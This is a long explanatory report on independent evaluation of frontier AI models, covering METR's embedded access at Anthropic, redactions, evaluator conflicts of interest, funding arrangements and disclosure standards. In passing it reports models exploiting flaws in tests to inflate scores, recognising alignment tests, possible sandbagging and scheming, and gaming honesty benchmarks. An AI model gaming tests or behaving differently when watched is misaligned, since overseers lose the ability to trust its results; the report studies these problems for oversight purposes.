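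Accenture's customers may also make it a better evaluator, because it knows what businesses ask agents to do and could design scenarios closer to real work than those of a research group with no clients. Whether the public benefits depends on what Accenture reports. Anthropic acknowledged in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should have access to or how they should report their findings.

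### METR's terms

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reported that the team's access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses the team publishes. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain kinds of sensitive findings, and METR may comment on the redactions.

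These terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. They would give a developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, but no right to remove findings just because they are unfavorable. The evaluator should say whether a redaction affects the conclusions, and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer should then publish its response, including which recommendations it intends to adopt.

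Access alone doesn't make an assessment reliable. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Embedded work may be especially hard to repeat, because anyone with access to a released model can rerun a published test on it, but only people the developer lets in can repeat an inspection of its internal records.

### What readers could see in November

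On 5 November METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. The assessment is a good example of how redaction works, although it didn't cover the honesty of Anthropic's models. Its data came from an arrangement that predated the October announcement. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that from 12 August to 29 October METR could see unreleased models' benchmark scores and internal measurements from training, and could question Anthropic's researchers. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

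Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure is very uncertain, and METR said it would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Readers can check only part of METR's reasoning because Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that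 the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable to competitors. But METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different figure from it. Readers can use METR's table to see which claims they have to take on trust, but not to decide whether to trust METR on them.

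Even so, readers learned something they would not have learned from Anthropic. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version of the same document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic's public statement may have been accurate, but readers could easily have taken it to mean a factor well below two.

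A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Does METR contradict its hosts?

METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's safety arguments several times. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that one section did not adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. It also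 found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR published its original review alongside an updated one that covers the changes Anthropic was expected to make, so readers can see what METR thought before Anthropic responded. METR noted in the updated review that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to keep some of the evidence out of the report.

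Another review, published in March, concerned behavior more directly. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging people's work. METR agreed, but thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment. It also pointed to some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, and suspected there might be more. METR said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

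These reviews are good evidence that METR doesn't simply approve what Anthropic gives it, since METR publicised a miscounted survey answer. But in all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's judgment that the risk was low. That judgment may well have been right, since none of these models has caused a catastrophe. However, a developer can accept criticism of its reasoning more easily than a finding that its model is too dangerous to use. The reviews can't show what METR would do if it reached that conclusion, or how Anthropic would respond.

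METR has been unusually open about how its relationships with companies affect its work. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR wrote that the need to stay on good terms with them influenced its decision to offer them a silent exit and made it slower to object to redactions. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, though it stands by its conclusions.

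Any careful researcher would drop a claim that doesn't hold up, but doing so would bias the report if METR applied this standard more strictly to unfavorable claims than to favorable ones. Suppose a draft contains ten weak claims, five favorable to the company and five unfavorable. If the evaluator removes four unfavorable claims and only one favorable one, the report becomes more favorable even though every deletion was justified. METR doesn't say whether it cut favorable claims in the same way.

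### Ties between METR and Anthropic

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a blog post published when few of the October terms were public yet, mainly discusses the day-to-day independence of METR's staff. Gyges thinks METR is too close to Anthropic, too small and too easy to remove. Some of the evidence comes from METR, which had disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies". METR also works in a shared research center that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, because an auditor can't normally examine the accounts of people they have lived with or dated.

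The financial ties are less direct. Gyges reports that the main funders of Coefficient Giving are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Under its old name, Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center, which METR was originally part of. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but it recently received $10 million from a program that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute.

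Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that this money would end up at METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges also accuses Amodei of proposing METR to undermine real regulation, but offers no direct evidence of that motive. The ties would matter even if both suspicions were wrong, because they give some people around METR a financial or personal interest in Anthropic's success, although nobody has shown that this changed any of METR's findings.

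METR's refusal to take developers' money only partly removes its conflict of interest, because developers also give it free tokens, which are worth money. Gyges estimates that METR could sell its tokens for many millions of dollars if it were dishonest. METR can't pay salaries with tokens, so losing them would not close the organisation, but it would make its research much more expensive. The case for accepting them is that an evaluator has to run the models, and paying full price would leave it less money for staff. METR could reduce the conflict by publishing the value of the tokens each developer gives it.

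METR told the press that it had about 35 employees, and Gyges doubts that more than a tiny fraction work directly on evaluating models. That guess looks too low, because METR lists 25 technical staff and has placed six people at Anthropic alone. Six people can't follow everything a company with thousands of employees does, but they don't have to if they can choose what to inspect. The back-checks in Gujarat worked even though they covered only a fifth of the auditors' readings. But if Anthropic can refuse requests, it has some influence over what they inspect.

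Anthropic can also end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss a government supervisor. Because Anthropic announced METR's access so publicly, cancelling it would attract a lot of attention, but answering requests slowly or declining more of them would attract much less. Charnock and colleagues therefore want access rights written into a contract before the work begins, and they want developers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse information. They also want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to an oversight body such as the company's board.

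### Do evaluations lend developers legitimacy?

Some people who fear that AI could cause human extinction think voluntary evaluations do more harm than good. They argue that developers should have to prove a model safe before building or releasing it, while evaluators accept that developers may continue until somebody finds a danger. Developers can also point to outside scrutiny, even though the evaluator cannot stop a release. On this view, even a strict and honest evaluator could make a reckless company look responsible.

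Defenders answer that lawmakers can't require good evaluations until somebody has worked out how to do them, and that such laws are easier to pass when organisations already have working methods. That is a reasonable case for experimenting now, but it doesn't justify developers presenting the experiments as proof of safety. The public is more likely to misread the experiments as companies publicise their evaluators more.

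Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, shares part of the critics' concern. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because developers rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment benchmarks may just mean that training taught the models to game them. Cotra argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgment, so the evidence needs to be public. Six weeks later, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that her colleagues had found most useful.

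## How should a commercial evaluator be owned, paid and chosen?

METR can refuse developers' fees because donors cover its costs. A commercial evaluator has to earn its income, and developers are the obvious customers because they have the money and control access to unreleased models. The evaluator could also sell to buyers of AI or to insurers, or work for a consortium, a pooled fund, a government or a charity. All of these payers have a stake in the results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several alternatives to payment by the developer, finds little evidence on how well they work, and recommends none of them.

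### When the developer pays

An evaluator that works directly for a developer can start as soon as a model is ready, and the developer has a reason to explain how the model works. But both gain from a lenient report, and the evaluator is not always deterred from writing one, even when it has a great deal to lose. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company. It ignored signs of fraud, as Koivula and Tlaie recount in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025), and collapsed soon after Enron did.

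A company can also pay for a review without choosing the reviewer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a firm it regulates. According to Kalkar and colleagues, either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays either way. A reviewer the regulator appoints has less reason to please the firm, but it may want to please the regulator instead, which could mean finding fault.

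### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

Where developers do choose their evaluators, the most detailed safeguards come from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network that Transluce founded and chairs. Its eight founding members included METR, SecureBio and the RAND Corporation. The members therefore wrote rules for their own work, much as the computer makers did. The rules, known as AEF-1, are a standard and checklist that Transluce's *Governance* page dates to 4 December 2025. Bak-Coleman quotes several of the conditions:

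- The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- The evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any equity stake that a competitor of the developer holds in it.
- The evaluator must state whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.

Kalkar and colleagues also commend a recusal rule from 2025 guidance by Conrad Stosz (Transluce) and others. Under the rule, people should not evaluate a developer if they or their immediate family members own shares in it.

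The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, goes further by asking that developers not own or govern their embedded evaluators, or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings, keep full editorial control, and be open about the access they received. Developers should also embed several organisations and let them explain where they disagree. The letter appeared on 18 September, the day Anthropic announced its contract with Accenture. That contract would probably break the rule on other business, because Accenture uses Claude Code heavily.

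Bak-Coleman found gaps in AEF-1. Its employment question covers only current jobs, whereas the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. One person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job at Anthropic, yet METR could correctly answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed these discussions itself, although the checklist did not require it to. Another METR researcher worked on the report that covered OpenAI soon after leaving that company, and the completed checklist did not mention this.

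AEF-1's rule on control also names only the developer under test. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has that stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The American Heart Association has stricter rules on such ties for its medical guidelines. Panel members with ties to the maker of a competing product may discuss the relevant recommendations but not vote on them. An evaluator could similarly let staff with a conflict of interest explain a test but not grade its results.

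Brundage and colleagues also point to evaluators' hope of being invited back. This is harder to deal with, and it also affects evaluators that charge nothing.

### Buyers and insurers

Buyers of AI mostly want to hear about faults before they sign a contract, so an evaluator funded by their subscriptions has less reason to flatter developers. But worrying reports also help sell renewals, and some subscribers may want favorable results, as with Egan-Jones's bond ratings. Subscriptions limit who learns the results, since few people will pay for a ranking they can read for free. The results also usually come after the model's release.

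Insurers lose money when a policyholder causes harm, so they have a strong reason to want accurate assessments. Combining insurance with inspection is an old idea. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It became the first TÜV, one of the German organisations that now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. In their paper, Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services". Two of the paper's many authors worked at the AI Underwriting Company, and one of them, Rajiv Dattani, also sits on METR's board.

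A boiler explosion is obvious, but an agent that cheats successfully may never cause a claim, so an insurer has little reason to pay for finding that dishonesty. Limits on cover also weaken its incentive to prevent even obvious disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $50 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that undergo credible evaluations, but concede that this is difficult because AI risks are global, and that it would need strong liability laws.

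An insurer could gain from exaggerating risks as well, because frightened companies buy more cover. It would also have a commercial reason to keep good risk data to itself, which would leave the public no better informed.

### Consortia, governments and donors

Developers already have an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, that could run common tests. It describes outside assessments as a complement to its members' internal ones, for use "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). A consortium would have plenty of expertise, and every member would be keen to find faults in its rivals' models. But all the members would gain from an easy test, as the computer makers did from TPC-B. A consortium would also struggle to keep up with new models. The TPC took more than 15 years to deal with misleading discounts, while according to Kalkar and colleagues, leading AI developers release a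 new model about every two months.

A government evaluator needs a budget rather than customers. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts the budget of CAISI, the American testing center, at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic assessment. Anthropic expects to invest $200 million a year alongside Accenture, more than 13 times as much. The UK's institute is better funded than CAISI, with £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff, according to Brundage and colleagues.

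A government that wants its country's AI companies to succeed could also welcome lenient findings about them and alarming ones about foreign rivals. Outsiders would struggle to detect any resulting bias if the process were secret. The Cato Institute (2026) complained that the White House's evaluation framework would not disclose its criteria, the companies it covered or the "trusted partners" involved.

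Governments could instead hire commercial evaluators. Scale AI, itself a commercial evaluator, proposes that the government choose which risks to test for and that third parties build and run the tests. Scale AI could expect to win some of that work, but its proposal would at least stop developers from deciding what to test.

Critics suspect donor-funded evaluators of bias toward both reassuring and alarming findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many of the AI Evaluator Forum's members depend on a small circle of donors and share staff and advisers with the industry. Donors with investments in AI companies could lose money from a harsh report, and Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets such stakes go undisclosed. Many of the same donors belong to effective altruism, a charitable movement in which many people fear that AI could cause human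 extinction. A donor with that fear may find an alarming report more convincing than a reassuring one. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have come under attack for their ties to the movement.

A grant doesn't give an evaluator access to a developer's models either. Open Philanthropy, then one of the field's main funders, noted that outside evaluators already faced significant limits on access. The 2026 paper *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* argues more broadly that independence depends on who controls the computing power, data, funding and models, as well as on the evaluator. Kenya, for example, got access through a joint government test of AI agents, but the public record does not show how long that access would last.

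### A fund that chooses the evaluator

Kalkar and colleagues want developers to pay for evaluations without choosing who does them. In their proposal, a public or nonprofit body decides which evaluators qualify, and a separately governed fund administrator handles the money and the assignments:

1. The law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance, on a sliding scale that reflects the work involved.
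2. Qualified evaluators bid for each job by submitting a plan that sets out the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need.
3. A committee checks the bidders' competence, security and conflicts of interest, and compares prices only among those that pass. If several are suitable, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
4. The developer may object to the chosen evaluator because of a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but may not pick another.
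5. The administrator pays when the evaluator reaches agreed milestones, such as delivering the evidence and the final report. It does not need to see the findings.

An evaluator earns nothing extra for a favorable result or for finding more failures. Some of the funding goes into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto them.

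In the leniency model, this would almost eliminate a developer's influence over the evaluator's next job. The evaluator would have to please the administrator instead. That is an improvement if the administrator rewards accuracy, but if the administrator came to see a long list of faults as a sign of good work, evaluators would soon report more faults.

The precedents support parts of the plan better than the whole. They show that a compulsory fee can work. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board collects one from public companies, and drug companies have paid for the government's review of their products since 1992. But the board uses its fees to oversee auditors, whom American companies still hire themselves. The better evidence for assigning evaluators centrally comes from Gujarat, where the assignments were random and needed no bidding. Bidding for every new model could easily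 take longer than the two months between releases. The administrator could avoid this by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a year or two, but the two would then get to know each other better.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a similar arrangement in which a federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, oversee them and assign them to audits. Garcia and Siegel Singh prefer private auditors under federal oversight partly because they expect recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent and more partisan.

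But their industry fee would be opt-in, which is a serious weakness because a developer whose model often lies could stay out. Those that joined would also have some power over the clearinghouse. If five developers contributed equally, losing one would cost it a fifth of its fee income. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's content decisions, has a similar problem. Meta put $130 million for the board into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the money. Developers in a voluntary scheme could also advertise their membership. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

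Koivula and Tlaie's earlier plan would also depend on developers choosing to join. In 2025, they suggested that each top company might pay 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million, into a fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and pay them.

Some of the people proposing these systems could profit from them. Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury list Humane Intelligence PBC, an evaluation company, as an affiliation, and their two co-authors list another company, Civitaas Insights. They recommend extending independent evaluation to businesses that use AI and spending part of the fund on new entrants, both of which would create work for small evaluators. This is a reason to be more skeptical of their claims about how much evaluation is necessary. The fund shouldn't be rejected on these grounds, because the case for separating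 payment from the choice of evaluator also rests on the Gujarat evidence.

### Safeguards that a company could adopt now

A compulsory fund needs a law, but a commercial evaluator could adopt several other protections on its own.

An evaluator could fix its fees in advance, so that no client can pay more for a good result. But a client who dislikes the result can still hire someone else next time, and a fixed fee makes thorough work less profitable. If an evaluator charges $200,000 for work that costs $150,000, a surprising result that needs $80,000 of extra runs turns a $50,000 profit into a $30,000 loss. Money set aside for follow-up work would help, as long as the client doesn't control its release.

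A ban on owning shares in developers removes an obvious conflict of interest but shrinks the already small pool of evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Some good candidates come from developers, and Koivula and Tlaie note that these candidates often cannot sell their shares for some time. Barring them from evaluating their former employer is more practical than refusing to hire them. Brundage and colleagues also want a cooling-off period for anyone moving between developers and evaluators, in either direction, which would make a job offer during an evaluation less tempting.

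Kalkar and colleagues would stop evaluators from selling repairs or advice to the companies they evaluate. Even if the evaluator that found a fault knows best how to fix it, it can explain the fault, and what evidence would show that the developer has fixed it, without charging for the repair. A bigger problem is that the evaluator could still sell protection to the developer's customers. The AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other business is stricter in another respect. If it applied to public rankings, Gray Swan would have to choose between ranking OpenAI's models and selling its platform to OpenAI.

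Failure First, a small AI safety group, suggests that no client or funder should provide more than 30% of an evaluator's revenue, so an evaluator would need at least four sources of income. Four developers paying 25% each would satisfy the rule, but the evaluator would still depend entirely on developers and could lose them all by getting a reputation for harshness. A new company would also break the rule with its first contract. A limit on the total share of income from developers would be more useful, perhaps with an exemption for start-ups in their first few years.

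Rotating evaluators prevents long, comfortable relationships with developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that companies listed in the UK already have to change auditors periodically. But Gujarat limited auditors to three consecutive years at a plant, and most of them still under-reported pollution. A departing auditor had little to gain from that plant, but other plants could see how lenient it had been. Rotation also loses the knowledge an evaluator has built up about a developer's models. If a developer releases a model every two months, an evaluator that leaves after three years has seen about 18 of them.

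A wall between sales and research would keep the people who grade the tests from knowing what each developer buys, and their pay would not depend on sales. This is hard to maintain in a small company, where a founder may lead the research and also own shares. Even a successful wall may not be enough. One rating agency's monitoring team judged mortgage securities more accurately than its business-oriented colleagues did, but the agency still issued the less accurate ratings. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry, has separate committees for research and review, both independent of its sponsors. A commercial evaluator could similarly let an outside committee decide what to publish, since pressure from a sales department would do the most damage to that decision.

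Rotation is the only one of these measures that restricts a client's choice of its next evaluator, and it excludes just one candidate. All of these measures are worth having, but they leave most of the incentive to be lenient in place.

### When alarm pays

Most conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent leniency, but an evaluator that sells protection can also gain from making AI look worse than it is. Gray Swan is in this position, and Apollo Research may be too. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is about the risk of models secretly subverting their developers. The web page that carries it also advertises Apollo's product Watcher, and the company's site has a section on monitoring. There is no evidence that Apollo has exaggerated anything. People who sincerely believe that models may scheme would naturally study the problem and build tools against it, though that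 belief can affect how they judge doubtful cases.

An alarmist evaluator doesn't need to invent results. It can choose scenarios with unusually strong temptations and count every doubtful case as cheating.

Developers are likely to challenge claims that exaggerate their own models' faults, much as CrowdStrike fought NSS Labs's rating, but not scores that are too good. Unfairly alarming findings about a named model are therefore more likely to be exposed than unfairly lenient ones. This check doesn't apply to general claims, such as that AI agents cannot be trusted without monitoring, because no single developer suffers enough to contest them.

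The two biases can also occur together. An evaluator that sells tests to a few big developers and protection to everyone else would benefit most from a ranking in which its biggest clients look good and most other models look dangerous. Gray Swan's cheating table roughly fits this pattern, but an unbiased table would too if OpenAI's and Anthropic's models really do cheat less.

Kalkar and colleagues' ban on extra pay for finding more failures would help only with evaluators that work for the fund, but their requirement for a written plan before testing would help with other evaluators too. An evaluator has less room to push the result in either direction if it has to define cheating and choose its scenarios in advance, and label anything it adds later as exploratory.

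### Comparing the arrangements

Evaluators paid from a compulsory fund would have the least incentive to be lenient, but no such fund exists for AI. Until one does, it makes sense to combine evaluations that developers pay for, which can draw on inside information, with unsolicited tests that someone else pays for. The research on Egan-Jones suggests that a second assessor, paid by a different party, can improve the first one's work even if the second's ratings are no better.

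| Arrangement | Who gains from leniency | Who gains from alarm | Expertise and speed | Where tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays directly | The developer, and an evaluator that wants more work | Rivals, and evaluators that also sell protection | Fast and well informed | Bond ratings, Accenture at Anthropic |
| Developer pays under safeguards | The same parties, mainly through future work and access | The same parties, and a reviewer eager to please a regulator | Recusals reduce the number of available experts | Apollo Research, British skilled-person reviews |
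| Buyers or subscribers pay | Buyers that have already chosen a model | An evaluator that wants subscribers | Results usually come after release | Egan-Jones, NSS Labs's public tests |
| Insurers pay | An insurer that wants to win a large client | An insurer that wants to sell more cover | Strong on insured losses, weak on hidden dishonesty | German boiler inspections |
| Vendor consortium runs the tests | All members, if the test is easy | Each member, when a rival is under test | Expert, but slow to change its rules | SPEC, the TPC |
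| Voluntary fund assigns evaluators | Contributors, and a fund afraid of losing them | Evaluators, if the fund rewards them for finding faults | Depends on who joins | Meta's Oversight Board is a partial precedent |
| Compulsory fund assigns evaluators | Developers, though they cannot choose the evaluator | Evaluators, if the fund rewards them for finding faults | Bidding may take longer than a release cycle | Gujarat's pollution audits are the closest precedent |
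| Government pays | Politicians who favor domestic developers | Politicians who want to restrict foreign rivals | Depends on the budget | UK AI Security Institute, CAISI |
| Donors pay | Donors with money in AI companies | Donors who fear AI | Expert, but reliant on developers for access | METR |

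## What should an evaluator disclose with each result?

Everyone who might pay for an evaluation has a stake in the results, so readers need enough information to judge each result for themselves. AI evaluators could publish a counterpart to the TPC's full disclosure report, even if they keep their scenarios secret. Each disclosure in the table would expose a particular abuse or mistake.

| What to disclose | What it could expose |
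|---|---|
| Who paid for the test, how much, and what else they buy from the evaluator | Other business that gives the evaluator a reason to be lenient |
| Who chose the models and scenarios, and when | A test that avoids a client's known weaknesses |
| The exact model version, instructions, tools and reasoning limit | A score from a version that customers don't get |
| All runs, including repeated, discarded and unpublished ones | Selective publication |
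| How the grader made decisions, and how often people disagreed with it | Lenient grading |
| The margin of error, and the number of different scenarios | Rankings that depend on luck |
| Who had seen the scenarios before, and any signs that the model recognised the test | Training on the test, and evaluation awareness |
| What the evaluator removed from the report, at whose request and why | Bad news hidden as a security risk |
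| The developer's reply and the evaluator's answer to it | The evaluator's own mistakes |
| When the result expires | An old score used to sell a new model |

Kalkar and colleagues argue that results should expire and that a finding should cover only the model version and uses tested, not a brand or a whole family of models.

Some of these disclosures can greatly change how a result should be interpreted. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), METR's raw results suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR stopped counting successes the model achieved by exploiting flaws in the test. In another case, Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose when high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its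 reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, so the scores alone would have made the result look more reassuring than it was.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026), guidance from a group of government AI institutes, recommends comparing automated graders with human judgments on a representative sample. Evaluators who refine a test as they go should also record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then check whether an evaluator had loosened its definition of cheating after seeing a client's score.

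### A model that is "97 percent honest"

Suppose an evaluator called Larkfield announces that a model called Osprey is "97 percent honest". Larkfield gave Osprey 200 scenarios in which the model had a reason to lie, and an automated grader marked six of the answers as lies. The figure falls with each further disclosure.

| What Larkfield discloses | Honest answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The headline figure counts every answer that the grader did not mark as a lie | 194 of 200 | 97% |
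| Osprey dodged the question in 80 of those answers, which leaves 120 direct ones | 114 of 120 | 95% |
| People reread the direct answers and found four lies that the grader had missed | 110 of 120 | 92% |
| Larkfield ran two more sets of scenarios, checked them in the same way, and did not publish them | 340 of 400 | 85% |
| Osprey's developer had already seen the first set, but not the other two | 230 of 280 | 82% |

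Larkfield could defend its treatment of evasive answers, since MASK doesn't count them as lies either. But most customers would take "97 percent honest" to mean that Osprey nearly always tells them the truth as it sees it. Osprey did so in only 110 (55%) of the first 200 scenarios.

Osprey lied in 8% of its direct answers on the first set, which the developer saw early, and in 18% on the two unpublished sets. The early look doesn't prove that the developer trained Osprey on those scenarios, which may just have been easier, but the results from the unpublished sets are safer to rely on.

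Even the 82% is uncertain. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar situations, the 95% confidence interval would be about 77% to 86%. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives a similar example. A model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions has an interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that scores 87 may be no better.

Larkfield's remaining disclosures affect how to interpret the figure, though not how it was calculated. Larkfield tested a preview version of Osprey and instructed it to be honest, an instruction the public product doesn't include. The developer paid $150,000 for the test and pays Larkfield $1.2 million a year for monitoring software. The contract also let the developer decide which results Larkfield could publish.

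The developer's reply might raise the figure again. For example, the developer might point out that three of the ten lies in the first set came from scenarios where Osprey was asked to write fiction. If Larkfield agrees and drops those three answers, the share for that set rises from 92% to 94%.

Larkfield can therefore support a much narrower claim than its headline, namely that a preview version of Osprey, when told to be honest, lied in about 18% of its direct answers on scenarios the developer had not seen.

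### What evaluators report now

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting the context of an evaluation. It covers who the evaluators are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. Evaluators also have to justify their methods and state their assumptions and limitations.

Staufer and colleagues used the template to score 20 reports on leading AI systems from 2023 to 2025. A report received 0 for saying nothing about a topic, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 1.15 for methods, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for the selection and payment of evaluators. Only three reports scored above 0 for selection and payment. Developers wrote all three, and mostly described their arrangements with people who took the tests for comparison,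 not with the evaluators.

None of the seven reports from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes received any credit in that category. The scores cover only what each report contained, and an evaluator may describe its funding elsewhere, so the lack of credit doesn't mean that evaluators were hiding conflicts of interest. But a reader shouldn't have to search an evaluator's website to learn who paid for a result. No report included criteria for when its findings would be out of date.

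Of the 21 governance frameworks, such as laws and policies, that Staufer and colleagues examined, only eight called for information about the integrity of the evaluation process, such as how evaluators were paid, and only two called for information about evaluators' access.

The checklist in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), designed for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, concentrates on measurement. It includes the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty, how well graders agreed, and what result would prove the conclusion wrong. It has no item on who paid for the evaluation.

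*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to developers' reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Eight of the 23 criteria were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the other seven, which include giving a sample question and a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the developers were not ignoring an agreed standard.

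A test's format can hide a newer model's improvement. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which they had to pick one correct answer. When the test's creators later asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, uses software to gather published results into a common format and mark what is missing. Of about 50,000 results, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting that another tester would need to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the recommended documentation. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outsider had reported results for the same model and benchmark. The outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

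Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the software did not read. The format also labels each result as first-party, third-party or collaborative, but it relies on evaluators to describe that relationship accurately. The label wouldn't show that a third party such as Larkfield also sells software to the developer.

An honesty evaluator could take questions about money from Audit Cards, questions about measurement from STREAM and a common format from Evaluation Cards. The newer official guidance is less helpful. Advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of what models tend to do, and OpenAI says its playbook doesn't try to settle how outsiders should conduct them.

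### Matching the claim to the access

An evaluator who has only sent questions to a model should sound less confident than one who has inspected the developer's records. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference clear. The levels apply to audits of a company's safety and security, and each includes the access given at the level below it.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
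|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several model versions and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documentation | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months, with internal documents, sample logs and staff interviews | Negligence and cherry-picked evaluation results | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
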